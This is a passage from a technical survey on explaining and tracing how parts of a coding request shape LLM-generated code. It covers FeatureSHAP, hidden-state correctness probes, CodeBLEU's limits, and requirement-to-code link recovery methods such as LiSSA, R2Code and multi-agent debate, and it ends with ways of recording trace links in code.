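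Even an accurate version would not show which requirement a line violates, and often no single line is at fault. The string function lacks a check for digits, but each of its lines would be fine in a program that had one. Building the graphs also takes a lot of computation, and He and colleagues skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, a limit that many ordinary coding requests exceed.

### Correctness in the hidden states

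A simpler approach uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer calculates for each token. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, gave models pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same tasks and looked for a direction in which the hidden states differed. One way to find it is to subtract the average state for incorrect programs from the average for correct ones. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but in an example with two, averages of (3, 1) for correct programs and (1, 2) for incorrect ones would give the direction (2, −1). A new program with the state (2, 1) would then score 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, and one with the state (1, 1) would score 1, so the first would be more likely to be correct.

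This signal was more reliable for identifying correct programs than the model's output probabilities or its stated confidence. But the best accuracy for each model and benchmark was only 41% to 63%, compared with 25% for choosing at random among four programs.

In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tried 576 combinations of model, data and method and found that no single configuration was best. The best prompt wording and the best place to read the hidden states differed between the two benchmarks.

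They also suspected that the pairs differed in too many irrelevant ways, such as variable names and style, so they made each incorrect program by planting one small bug in a correct one, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus. On BigCodeBench, the resulting direction separated these pairs very well, but it didn't help rank programs that models had written. A detector that works on planted bugs may therefore fail on the mistakes reviewers encounter in practice.

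Hidden states can indicate that a program is likely to fail before the model writes any code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and it predicted whether the program would pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicted this better than chance, but the hidden state was still predictive after correcting for length. Since no program exists yet, the signal probably reflects how hard the task is for the model. It could help someone decide which requests need more careful testing, but it doesn't indicate which requirement the program will miss.

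All these methods need a model whose weights are available, except two measures in Kou and colleagues' comparison. Those two change the prompt and examine the resulting program, so the comparison could include GPT-4. BERT masking needs a new program for every word it tests, or about 30 for an average task in their study.

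## Scoring each part of a coding request by leaving it out

A developer who uses a commercial model usually can't inspect its gradients or hidden states, but can send it a shortened request and see how the code changes. FeatureSHAP turns this into a score for each part of the request. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, and the 2026 journal version added a comparison with TokenSHAP, the method it builds on. FeatureSHAP has five steps:

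1. A splitter cuts the request into parts, such as the task description, a constraint or the function's name and inputs.
2. A modifier removes one or more parts.
3. The model writes new code from the parts that remain.
4. A comparator measures how similar the new code is to the original code, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. A Shapley calculation divides the change among the parts.

Using parts instead of tokens saves a lot of computation. A 200-token request has 2²⁰⁰ subsets, a number with 61 digits. If the splitter groups the tokens into 8 parts, there are only 2⁸ = 256 subsets.

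GPT-4.1-mini splits written requests into parts and must copy the text exactly. Vitale and colleagues ran it ten times on each prompt from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. The most common split accounted for 86% of the runs on average, but only two of the ten for the least stable prompt. A part isn't always one requirement. One of the example splits given to the model treats "Note that:" as a separate part. Another part in that example combines the requirements that a search be case-sensitive and that it look for matches within the structure of the data.

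The comparator for code is CodeBLEU, which averages four measures. Two compare the wording, and one of these gives extra weight to the programming language's keywords. The third compares the syntax, and the fourth compares how values pass between variables.

### A worked example

Suppose a request for a string function has three parts: the task ("Write a function that generates a string"), "at least one number" and "a repeated character". The model writes code for every subset, with these invented similarities to the original code:

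| Parts kept | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three | 1.0 |
| Task, repeated character | 1.0 |
| Task, number | 0.5 |
| Number, repeated character | 0.3 |
| Task | 0.5 |
| Repeated character | 0.2 |
| Number | 0.1 |
| None | 0 |

If we add the task first, then the number, then the repeated character, the similarity rises to 0.5, stays there, and then rises to 1. The Shapley values, which average each part's contribution over all six possible orders, are 0.60 for the task, 0.35 for the repeated character and 0.05 for the number.

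In their experiments, however, Vitale and colleagues set the share of randomly sampled subsets to zero. As with Horovicz and Goldshmidt's TokenSHAP, this amounts to ranking the parts by leaving out one at a time. FeatureSHAP needed an average of seven altered prompts per coding request, whereas exact Shapley values for seven parts would require all 128 subsets. In the example, removing the task lowers the similarity by 0.7, removing the repeated character lowers it by 0.5, and removing the number doesn't change it. These changes are 58%, 42% and 0% of the total.

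TokenSHAP needed about 142 altered prompts per request. With GPT-4.1-nano, it took 51 seconds on average and cost about 1.5 cents, while FeatureSHAP took 15 seconds and cost about 0.2 cents.

The shares always add up to 100%, so, like CAGE's normalized weights, they don't show how much the code changed overall. The model also has little information without the task description, so the description can get a large share and leave a requirement with a small one. For these reasons, it helps to keep the similarities along with the shares.

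### Adding sentences that shouldn't matter

Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP by adding an irrelevant part to each request and checking whether it got a low score. In the first test, they added a nonsensical sentence, such as one about zebras that find their way through caves by sonar. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder (3, 7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-4.1-nano, all much weaker than current models. The added sentence got a mean score of 0.010 to 0.029 from FeatureSHAP, depending on the model, compared with 0.161 to 0.180 from random scoring.

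The second test used a more realistic addition, a part of some other BigCodeBench request. The researchers also had GPT-5-mini read each request and the resulting code and assign scores itself. The table gives the mean score of the added part, so lower is better:

| Model that wrote the code | Requests | FeatureSHAP | GPT-5-mini | TokenSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 114 | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.067 | 0.157 |
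| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 210 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.096 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 145 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 54 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.107 | 0.163 |

FeatureSHAP did significantly better than GPT-5-mini on the three Qwen models. On GPT-4.1-nano, the difference between them was not statistically significant.

These results look better than they are because of how the researchers chose the cases. To be sure that an added part was irrelevant, they kept only the requests for which the model wrote exactly the same code with and without it. When FeatureSHAP removes the added part, the original request is left, which should produce the same code again. The similarity should therefore be 1, which almost automatically gives the added part the lowest possible score. The averages are probably above zero because a model's output can vary slightly between runs, even with settings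 meant to prevent this.

TokenSHAP doesn't have this advantage because it removes one word at a time. This leaves a broken version of the added sentence in the request, and the researchers hadn't checked that those versions produce the same code.

Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that low scores for irrelevant parts are necessary but not sufficient. A method could score every added part zero, assign random scores to the real requirements, and still pass the test. Passing shows that the software works correctly in an easy case, but it provides little evidence about the scores of real requirements.

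The discarded cases may be more informative. After excluding requests with more than 12 parts, the researchers had about 990 left, and the nonsense test kept at most 395 of them for any model. So for every model, adding a sentence unrelated to the task changed the code in at least 60% of requests. Many of these changes may be trivial, such as a different variable name, but removing a real requirement can also cause trivial changes, and CodeBLEU counts them. An analyst could measure how much the code changes after adding a few nonsensical sentences, and disregard any requirement whose removal changes it no more than that.

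### What users thought of the scores

Vitale and colleagues also asked 37 people to rate six of FeatureSHAP's explanations, three for generated code and three for summaries of code. The participants came from the researchers' academic network. Eighteen were PhD students, eight were master's students and seven worked in industry. Each explanation highlighted the parts of the input, using darker colors for higher scores.

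On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave a median rating of 4 for both faithfulness and usefulness, for code as well as summaries. The lowest median for faithfulness was 3, for the second coding example. For faithfulness, participants rated whether the most strongly highlighted parts were also the most important for the output. But they saw only the input, the output and the highlights, so they could only rate how plausible the explanations were.

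The usefulness ratings are also only opinions. The survey didn't test whether people made better decisions with the highlights than without them, and some comments suggest the highlights could mislead people. One participant wrote that the highlighting "clearly maps requirements to code sections", which it doesn't do, because each score applies to the whole program. Another thought the highlighting helped show whether the model had dealt with all the requirements. A third worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted parts well while overlooking problems with the rest. Vitale and colleagues reply that the scores are meant to support a developer's judgment, not replace it.

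### Similar code can behave differently

A similarity score can't show whether code meets a requirement. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, give the example of a function that checks whether a text reads the same backwards. Changing "not equal" to "equal" in one comparison makes the function wrong, but the two versions have a surface similarity (the average of their text and syntax similarity) of 0.99 out of 1. A correct version written differently scores only 0.48.

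Dristi and Dwyer found that scores from CodeBLEU and three other popular measures vary with surface similarity even among programs that behave identically, with CodeBLEU among the most affected. In *CONCUR* (2026), a benchmark for programs that do several things at once, some incorrect programs had higher CodeBLEU scores than correct ones.

FeatureSHAP lets the analyst replace the comparator. Dristi and Dwyer compare programs by running both on 1,000 to 2,000 automatically generated inputs and counting how often the outputs match. With this comparator, renaming a variable wouldn't count as a change, but reversing a comparison would. It would need adjustment for the string function, whose output is random.

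### Two readings of a low score

Vitale and colleagues point out that a requirement can score near zero for two reasons. The model may have ignored it, in which case the code may be wrong, or the model would have met it anyway, as when the standard way of finding prime factors returns them in ascending order. In both cases, removing the requirement leaves the code the same, so the score doesn't show which happened.

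With CodeBLEU, a third possibility is that the requirement mattered but removing it changed only a small piece of the code, such as the number in `range(6)`.

A test of the requirement can separate these explanations:

1. Write a test that checks only this requirement, such as whether every string contains a digit.
2. Generate several programs from the complete request and run the test on each.
3. Remove the requirement, generate several more programs and run the same test.
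4. Run the tests for the other requirements on both sets of programs.

The results of steps 2 and 3 can be read as follows:

| With the requirement | Without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most programs pass | Most pass | The model would have met it anyway |
| Most fail | Most fail | The model ignored it or couldn't implement it |
| Most pass | Most fail | It mattered, but the similarity score missed this |
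| Most fail | Most pass | Its wording misled the model |

Vitale and colleagues decided not to compare the original code with the altered code by their test results, because both may fail, which would show no difference. That is a problem for a method that needs a score for every part of the request. But a developer who wants to know whether the code meets a requirement learns that it doesn't as soon as the original code fails the test for that requirement.

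*On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tests each requirement separately. For example, one test for a dice game checks that all players start with zero points. A requirement counts as implemented if its test passes. The study repeats this over five runs to see how much the results vary.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Code*, show why it helps to test with and without the requirement. They asked recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi 3, to write programs that look up internet addresses. One defense against forged replies is to randomly vary the capitalization of each query and reject any reply whose capitalization doesn't match. The specification didn't mention this defense. 13 of 14 models named it when asked which security checks such a program needs, but none of the 42 programs included it.

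When Li and colleagues added the requirement to the specification, the success rate of the corresponding attack fell from 100% to 34%. The requirement influenced the code, but many programs still failed to meet it. Adding it changed only that check, while deleting a requirement already in the specification also weakened the programs against other attacks. Step 4 is needed because removing one requirement can change a program by changing how the model handles another.

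Deleting a requirement that the model meets anyway is risky, because a different model, or a new version of the same one, may not meet it. Yang and colleagues compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that after an update, models did more than 20% worse on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for this. But Yang and colleagues also found that models followed stated requirements less reliably as prompts grew longer, and Vitale and colleagues recommend removing parts with little influence to make prompts shorter. A reasonable compromise is to delete the requirement but keep its test, and run the test again after every update.

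Vitale and colleagues also suggest emphasizing a requirement that gets a low score and generating the code again. Testing the code first would be better, because a similar remedy that North and colleagues tried with gradient scores broke some programs that had been correct.

### Removing words from building rules

An analyst with access to a model's probabilities doesn't have to compare programs. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, studied models trained to convert building regulations into Python scripts, which software can use to check whether a design complies. They calculated a leave-one-out score for each word of a regulation by removing the word and measuring how much the log-probability of the same script fell.

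One rule requires the headroom in sheltered car parks to be at least 2.2 meters. If deleting "2.2" makes the script much less likely, the number gets a high score. Unlike CodeBLEU, this method can give a single number the weight it deserves. But deleting "not" from "shall not be less than" reverses the rule, so the score for "not" also includes the effect of stating the opposite rule.

Shi and colleagues wanted to know whether the scores depend on how a model was trained. They compared three ways of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights. LoRA adjusts a small set of added weights, and QLoRA does the same but stores the original weights less precisely to save memory. For each rule, they calculated the cosine similarity between two models' scores, which is 1 if the models weight the words in the same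 proportions and 0 if the scores are unrelated:

| Models compared | Rules | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA and QLoRA | 79 | 0.451 |
| Full fine-tuning and LoRA | 79 | 0.293 |
| Full fine-tuning and QLoRA | 79 | 0.288 |
| 3 and 7 billion parameters | 15 | 0.355 |
| 7 and 22 billion parameters | 15 | 0.208 |
| 3 and 22 billion parameters | 15 | 0.156 |

The first three rows use the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on the same kind of data, so the training method alone made a large difference. The fully fine-tuned model's scores differed significantly from those of the other two. Shi and colleagues also describe its scores as more focused. In a rule about drainage pumps, for example, the scores were concentrated on "pumping capacity" and "rainfall intensity". But this description is based on a few examples, and the statistical tests covered only the differences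 between models.

The evidence on model size is weaker. It comes from 15 rules, and the smallest model is from a different family than the other two, which are both Mistral models. In the published examples, the largest model gave more weight to numbers such as "2.2 metres" and to rule identifiers such as "4.3.11d". Shi and colleagues suggest that it had learned a more advanced way of interpreting rules. A simpler explanation for the identifiers is that the scripts may repeat them, for instance in a function's name, so deleting an identifier from the rule makes it hard to predict in the script.

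Larger models didn't necessarily write better scripts. Similarity to the reference scripts rose with model size up to about 7 billion parameters and then leveled off, although all the models compared used QLoRA, which may have held back the larger ones. The measure was CodeBERTScore, one of the four that Dristi and Dwyer found to favor code that merely looks alike. Checking whether a script applies the headroom rule correctly would require running it on one design with 2.1 meters of headroom and another with 2.3.

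## Finding links between requirements and finished code

Link recovery compares requirements with finished code and lists pairs of a requirement and a file that seems to implement it. Unlike FeatureSHAP and leave-one-out scores, it doesn't need the model that wrote the code, so it also works on a program that people wrote years ago. The list helps a developer who has to change a requirement find the files to open, but it doesn't show what influenced the code. If the developer or model recorded links while writing the code, there is less to recover, but such records are often missing or out of date.

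Finding links is hard partly because true links are rare. Researchers often use eTour, a Java program for tourists, as a benchmark. It has 58 requirements and 116 files, which make 6,728 possible pairs. Only 308 of these pairs (4.6%) are in the reference list of true links. For iTrust, a healthcare program, the share is about 1%.

### Precision, recall and F2

The requirements in eTour are use cases, which describe step by step how someone uses the program. In use case UC53, a tourist leaves feedback about a site. The program checks that the tourist hasn't already done so, validates the form, stores the vote and comment, and adds the site to the tourist's list of visited sites. The reference list links UC53 to six files. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods find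 only two of them.

Suppose a method lists these two files and two wrong ones. Three measures describe the result:

- Precision is the share of listed links that are correct: 2/4 = 0.50.
- Recall is the share of true links that the method lists: 2/6 ≈ 0.33.
- F2 combines precision P and recall R, with more weight on recall: 5PR / (4P + R) ≈ 0.36.

If precision were 0.33 and recall 0.50 instead, F2 would rise to 0.45. The more common F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), weights precision and recall equally and would be 0.40 in either case.

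Researchers give recall more weight because a missed link is harder to correct than a wrong one. A reviewer can reject a wrong link by reading one file. The reviewer would have to search the 112 files that the method didn't list to find a missing link for UC53, without knowing whether one exists.

### Comparing words and meanings

The oldest methods rely on a requirement and its code using the same words. A vector space model represents each requirement and each file as a vector of word counts, usually leaving out very common words, and calculates the cosine similarity between the vectors. Suppose a requirement contains "feedback" 3 times and "site" 4 times. A file with "feedback" 4 times and "site" 3 times has a similarity of (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, where each 5 is the length of a vector, √(3² + 4²). A file with "site" 3 times and "table" 4 times has a similarity of 12/25 = 0.48.

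This is a problem for UC53, because one of its six files, `SiteTableModel`, never mentions feedback, visits or comments. Another, `ControlData`, validates visits, but only 30 of its 281 lines are about that, so other words dominate the counts.

Latent semantic indexing compresses the word counts so that related words share a dimension. This lets "car" match "automobile", as Klemens (2025) explains in *On the Impact of Context on Automated Requirements-to-Code Traceability Link Recovery*. Newer methods use embedding models, neural networks that convert a whole text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning.

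Fuchß, Hey and colleagues, in *LiSSA*, compared these approaches with their own, which adds a language model. The table gives F2 in percent. Dronology is a program for controlling drones, and FTLR is an older method that matches single sentences of a requirement with single functions in the code:

| Method | eTour | iTrust | Dronology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector space model | 44.8 | 22.3 | 10.6 |
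| Latent semantic indexing | 45.3 | 25.4 | 12.4 |
| FTLR | 55.8 | 28.0 | 16.5 |
| Embeddings, 20 most similar files | 52.5 | 20.2 | 28.8 |
| LiSSA | 63.3 | 36.0 | 31.1 |

The results in the first two rows are optimistic. A vector space model needs a threshold above which a similarity counts as a link, and Fuchß and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on each project's reference list. A real user wouldn't have that list to choose a threshold with.

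Embeddings alone produce long lists with many errors. Taking 20 files for each of eTour's 58 use cases gives 1,160 links, so precision can't exceed 27% even if all 308 true links are among them. A similarity threshold doesn't solve the problem, because any threshold low enough to include most true links also lets in far more false ones. Klemens plotted similarities in five datasets and found that linked pairs were more similar on average than unlinked pairs, but that the two groups overlapped substantially.

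Klemens tried to separate the groups by changing what the embedding model reads, for instance by having a language model summarize each class in plain English first. Klemens also tried taking neighboring classes into account. For example, if a requirement says that authors can be removed from publications, a class called `PaperDisposalPlan` might look similar because of the word "paper", but it works with a class called `TrashBin`, which has nothing to do with authors. These changes helped only modestly and had to be chosen carefully.

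### Asking a model about each pair

LiSSA uses embeddings to shorten the list and a language model to make the decisions:

1. For each requirement, find the 20 files with the most similar embeddings.
2. Show the model the requirement and one of these files, and ask whether there is a traceability link between them. The model gives its reasoning and answers yes or no.
3. Keep the pairs for which it answered yes.

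On eTour, GPT-4o's answers raised precision from 21.6% to 40.9% and lowered recall from 81.5% to 73.4%. Splitting the requirements into sentences and the code into functions made the results worse on average. Fuchß and colleagues acknowledge that LiSSA isn't good enough for practical use, even with a person checking the links.

The first step also limits what the second can achieve, since it passes only the top 20 files to the model. In Banerjee and colleagues' version of the test, the first step missed 60 of the 308 true links in eTour and 134 of the 286 in iTrust.

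A stronger model can't recover those links, and it may also judge the remaining files more strictly. When Banerjee and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, precision on eTour rose to 53.8%, but recall fell to 54.9%, which lowered F2 from 63.3 to 54.7. On iTrust, both precision and recall improved. The wording of the question may also reduce recall. Fuchß and colleagues suspect that the term "traceability link" is too ambiguous for models, and a model that takes it to mean direct implementation will reject files that only support the implementation.

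### Matching the parts of a requirement

R2Code asks a more specific question. A language model divides each requirement into four layers and describes each piece of code in four matching layers:

| Requirement | Code |
|---|---|
| Intent | Purpose of the function |
| Actions | Control flow, such as branches and loops |
| Conditions | Changes to variables |
| Outputs | Return values or final states |

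For the requirement "The system shall log all requests", the intent is to maintain an audit trail, the actions are to record and save each request, the condition is that this happens for every request, and the output is a log entry that someone can look up later. The model scores how well each pair of layers matches from 0 to 1, once for whether the code covers the requirement and once for whether the requirement accounts for the code. R2Code averages the four scores in each direction and then combines the two averages.

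Averaging can hide an unmet condition. Suppose the string function, compared with "at least one number", scores 0.9 for intent, 0.9 for actions, 0.2 for conditions and 0.8 for outputs. The average is 0.7, but the low score for conditions points to the missing check. Someone who wants to assess the code as well as link it to requirements should therefore keep the four scores.

R2Code then has the model explain the link and checks the explanation against the requirement, but not against the code, so an explanation that mentions a function missing from the code could still pass. Removing the check raised precision on iTrust from 75.6% to 78.7% but lowered recall from 70.5% to 60.8%, so the check mainly helped find true links rather than filter out false ones.

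*R2Code* reports an average F1 of 73.1 on five datasets, compared with 68.1 for the best other method on each. These figures look far better than LiSSA's, but the datasets differ even where the names match. The iTrust dataset in *R2Code* has 335 requirements and 1,156 true links, while the version Fuchß and colleagues used has 131 and 286. A vector space model reached an F1 of 59 on the first and 22 on the second, so much of the gap between R2Code and LiSSA probably comes from the data. The paper's results are also inconsistent, because it reports that R2Code found all 1,156 correct links on iTrust, but a recall of 70.5% would mean about 815.

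### Writing the requirements from the code

Sometimes there are no written requirements, or only a short prompt. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *UserTrace*, start from the code and have language models write the requirements:

1. Software maps which parts of the code depend on which others.
2. A model describes each part, starting with those that depend on nothing else, so that it can use the earlier descriptions when it reaches the later ones. It then summarizes each file.
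3. A clustering algorithm groups closely connected files.
4. A second model writes a use case for each group, with help from a model that searches the web for background on the business. Another model reviews the result and asks for corrections.

The links come from the grouping, since each use case is about a known set of files. To score the links, Jin and colleagues compared each set with the sets in the reference list. They counted a match as correct if the two sets shared at least half of their combined files. For UC53, a set with four of the six true files and two wrong ones would just pass, because the two sets share four of their eight combined files.

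By this measure, UserTrace with GPT-4o had an F1 of 35.7 on eTour, slightly above FTLR's 34.8. On SMOS, a program for schools, UserTrace scored 14.6 and FTLR 19.1. On eTour, UserTrace is more precise than FTLR but has lower recall (30.2% against 35.1%), so FTLR would score higher on F2, which gives recall more weight (about 35 against 32).

The generated use cases may be more valuable than the links. A requirement that a model derives from code describes what the code does, so it can't reveal a fault by itself. But someone who reads that the string function returns "six characters, at least one of them repeated" may notice that the number is missing. In a small study, three developers checked AI-generated programs against their own requests. With UserTrace, their accuracy rose from 63% to 85% and their average time fell from 292 to 188 seconds. Each developer checked the programs both with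 and without UserTrace, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same program twice.

### Giving one model the whole repository

Models can now read far more text at once than they could when researchers designed LiSSA, so Banerjee and colleagues dropped the search step. They gave GPT-5 one requirement at a time, along with every file in the project, and tested three procedures.

In the single pass, the model lists all the files linked to the requirement. Banerjee and colleagues used two prompts. The conservative one is similar to LiSSA's prompt. The comprehensive one adds an instruction to maximize recall and prefer false positives over false negatives.

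In the critic-and-author version, a first model uses the comprehensive prompt to make a list of files. A critic marks files that seem wrong and gives reasons, but may not add files. An author then decides which files to keep. This can remove errors from the first list, but it can't recover a file that the list left out.

The debate has three stages:

1. One model lists the files that belong to the requirement, and another lists those that don't. Both give reasons.
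2. Each reviews the other's list and argues for the files it would move.
3. A judge reads both lists and all the arguments, then makes the final list.

The judge doesn't see the code, so a false statement about a file could mislead it unless the other side objects.

The table gives averages over eTour, iTrust and Dronology, in percent. The retrieval rows are Banerjee and colleagues' version of LiSSA with GPT-5:

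| Method | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Conservative | 43.6 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Retrieval | Comprehensive | 30.2 | 55.1 | 46.6 |
| Single pass | Conservative | 43.5 | 50.4 | 46.8 |
| Single pass | Comprehensive | 17.8 | 80.9 | 46.3 |
| Critic and author | Comprehensive | 26.9 | 66.5 | 49.4 |
| Debate | Conservative | 35.8 | 60.2 | 50.8 |
| Debate | Comprehensive | 24.5 | 71.0 | 49.5 |

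Banerjee and colleagues emphasize that reading the whole repository in a single pass raised recall from 42.3% to 80.9%, but that comparison changes the prompt as well as the method. When both methods used the conservative prompt, the single pass raised recall by 8 points at the same precision. When both used the comprehensive prompt, it raised recall by 26 points but lowered precision by 12, and F2 stayed about the same.

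Retrieval can't exceed an average recall of 59.5%, whatever the prompt, because its search step misses the remaining links. The single pass reads everything, so it doesn't have this limit, and it exceeded it on all three projects.

The top three F2 scores are within 1.4 points of each other. With only three projects, that is too close to say which procedure is best.

### What the precision means for a reviewer

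A precision of 17.8% means that a reviewer rejects more than four of every five links. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many extra true links the work uncovers. Adding up the three projects, which have 987 true links among 46,822 possible pairs, gives:

| Method | Links to check | True links found | Extra checks per extra true link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, conservative | 961 | 401 | – |
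| Single pass, conservative | 1,173 | 473 | 3 |
| Debate, conservative | 1,741 | 571 | 6 |
| Debate, comprehensive | 3,062 | 682 | 12 |
| Single pass, comprehensive | 4,759 | 788 | 16 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. A reviewer who moves from the comprehensive debate to the comprehensive single pass checks 1,697 more links and finds 106 more true ones, or one for every 16. Searching the pairs that the debate didn't list would find only one true link for about every 143. The extra work may be worthwhile in an audit where a missed link could be serious. A developer who just wants a good place to start reading would be better off with one of the first two rows.

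The table treats all checks as equally quick, but rejecting a file about a different subject may take seconds, while deciding whether a shared database class belongs to a requirement can take much longer. The table also leaves out the computation needed to run the models. In the single pass, the model reads the whole repository once for every requirement, and in the debate, the models read at least large parts of it several times.

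### Which requirements suit which method

Banerjee and colleagues also read the requirements and code to find out why the results varied so much. They concluded that retrieval works best when a requirement uses the same vocabulary as the code. This was true of 37 of the 57 eTour use cases they examined. Misleading comments do retrieval little harm as long as the right words appear. But even on eTour, retrieval had a lower F2 than the single pass with the same prompt (54.7 against 59.9).

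The single pass benefits from code with good comments and consistent names. iTrust's requirements are short fragments that often depend on one another, but 216 of its 226 classes have explanatory comments. With the conservative prompt, the single pass had an F2 of 52.5 on iTrust, compared with 43.2 for retrieval. In eTour, a class called `Tourist` is actually an on-screen form, and a name like that can mislead the model.

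Debate helps when the evidence is indirect or contradictory. One iTrust use case lets a health professional view a lab procedure, including the names of the patient and the technician. The procedure's record contains only ID numbers, so the program has to look up the names elsewhere. One of the files that does this, `AuthDAO`, is described as an authentication file and never mentions lab procedures. With the conservative prompt, the single pass found one of the six correct files and listed four wrong ones. The debate found three, including `AuthDAO`, and listed five wrong ones. With the comprehensive prompt, the debate found a fourth correct file but listed 12 wrong ones.

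Requirements that affect the whole program are difficult for every method. One in Dronology requires each waypoint to have a longitude, latitude and altitude, and the reference list links it to 76 of the 184 files. The conservative single pass found two of them and the comprehensive one found 28. For a requirement like this, a reviewer should use the comprehensive prompt or search the code for the data type.

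A project that already has some links can use them to train a classifier. Klemens cites results for one called TRAIL, which reached 56.8% precision and 65.8% recall on iTrust, for an F2 of about 64. That is higher than the score of any method Banerjee and colleagues tried on that project. But someone has to create the first links by hand, and such classifiers tend to do poorly on projects they weren't trained on.

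An agent that explores the code with tools might read only a small part of it and still be free to follow dependencies. Klemens built such an agent, but it had lower precision and recall than older retrieval methods, and its results depended heavily on its instructions and tools. Coding agents have improved a lot since that 2025 experiment, so its results are weak evidence of what a current agent could do.

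### Old benchmarks and imperfect reference lists

eTour and iTrust have been public for years, and a model may have seen the code, the requirements or even the reference links in training. Fuchß and colleagues say they can't rule this out, because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data. Such exposure would make language models look better than word-counting methods. It matters less for comparing retrieval with the single pass and the debate, because all of them used GPT-5.

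*Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (Alor, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) avoided testing models on code they had already seen by using two open-source projects that began after the models' training data ended. The best model reached F1 scores of 79.4 and 80.4, compared with 54.2 and 69.3 for the best older method, so models can link text to code that is new to them. But the texts were user guides and technical references, which often name the code they describe, so linking requirements is probably harder. Even when the models identified related code, their explanations of how it was related were completely correct only 43% to 71% of the time.

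Prompts can also leak answers. *TraceLLM* criticizes an earlier study for testing its prompts on the same links it had used to design them. This is a serious concern in link recovery because one added instruction raised the single pass's recall by 30 points.

The reference lists also have gaps. For UC53, the conservative single pass listed eight files, four of them correct according to the reference. One of the four counted as errors is `DBVisitBC`. Judging by the names, it contains the code for the functions declared in the interface `IDBVisitBC`, which the reference includes. The reference also includes both files of the matching pair, `IDBVisitPR` and `DBVisitPR`, so leaving out `DBVisitBC` looks like an oversight. Counting it as correct would raise precision from 0.50 to 0.63 and recall from 0.67 to 0.71. Nobody has measured how common such gaps are in these lists, so the true precision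 of the methods could be noticeably higher than the values in the tables.

All of these projects are also small, and most of the code is in Java. A company's main repository may have thousands of files and not fit into a model's input, which would make a search step necessary again.

### Related code isn't always correct code

Klemens suggests that people who can't read code could use link recovery to check AI-written programs. If the recovery is accurate, a requirement the model didn't implement will have no links, and code nobody asked for may have none either.

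This works only for requirements that the program doesn't address at all. *R2Code* counts a link as true if the code "fully or partially" implements the requirement, and Banerjee and colleagues' critic accepts files that only refer to the requirement. By either standard, the link from "at least one number" to `string.digits` is correct, so a tool could have perfect precision and recall without revealing that the string function fails this requirement.

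Current linking methods aren't accurate enough to reliably show even whether a requirement was neglected. The comprehensive single pass listed an average of 19 files per requirement, of which about three were right, so it would probably list some files for a requirement that the program doesn't implement. The conservative methods list fewer files, but they miss about half of the true links. A requirement without links is worth testing first, but the program may turn out to meet it. Likewise, a file without links may be unnecessary, or it may be a shared helper that no single requirement mentions.

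When a program obeys a prohibition, there may be no file to link to. For example, a program can obey the rule "don't store passwords in plain text" by not storing passwords at all. If it breaks the rule, a linking method would most likely find the file that stores the passwords. A reviewer should therefore treat a link from a prohibition as a possible violation until the code shows otherwise.

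## Putting requirement links into code as it is written

Trace links are easiest to record while code is being written, because the developer usually knows then which requirement each line serves. Many developers don't record them, because the work is tedious and the links soon go out of date. *ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) cites a survey of 55 practitioners in which 80% named cost as the main obstacle to traceability. A model that writes code can add the links at little extra cost, but someone still has to check them and keep them up to date.

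### Three places to keep a link

The simplest place is a comment on the line itself. traceSDD, a framework that Panda tested, requires one on every line that isn't trivial. Suppose a specification gives the string function's requirements the identifiers REQ-001.1.1 (six characters), REQ-001.1.2 (at least one number) and REQ-001.1.3 (a repeated character). The main lines of the function would then look like this:

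```python
pool = string.ascii_letters + string.digits         # [REQ-001.1.2]
s = ''.join(random.choice(pool) for _ in range(6))  # [REQ-001.1.1]
if any(s.count(c) > 1 for c in s):                  # [REQ-001.1.3]
```

A text search for a requirement's identifier finds all the code for that requirement, and the comment containing the identifier moves with its line when someone reorganizes the file.

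The second option is a separate file that maps line numbers to requirements and leaves the code uncluttered:

```yaml
file: generate.py
links:
  - {requirement: REQ-001.1.2, lines: 3}
  - {requirement: REQ-001.1.1, lines: 4}
  - {requirement: REQ-001.1.3, lines: 5-6}
```

Links that use line numbers break easily. If someone adds a line above the function, the link for "at least one number" points to `while True:`, and nothing reports an error. StrictDoc, a tool for requirements documents, can record the function's name instead. That link still works after the line is added, but it breaks if someone renames the function.

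ReqToCode makes the link part of the program. It reads the requirements from the tool where the team manages them and generates a named code element for each, which Schlathölter calls a Traceable. Developers refer to these elements in the code and the tests. A Java version of the string function might contain:

```java
String s = draw(6);
trace(REQ_001_1_1);

@Test void hasSixCharacters() {
    verifiesRequirement(REQ_001_1_1);
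    assertEquals(6, generate().length());
}
```

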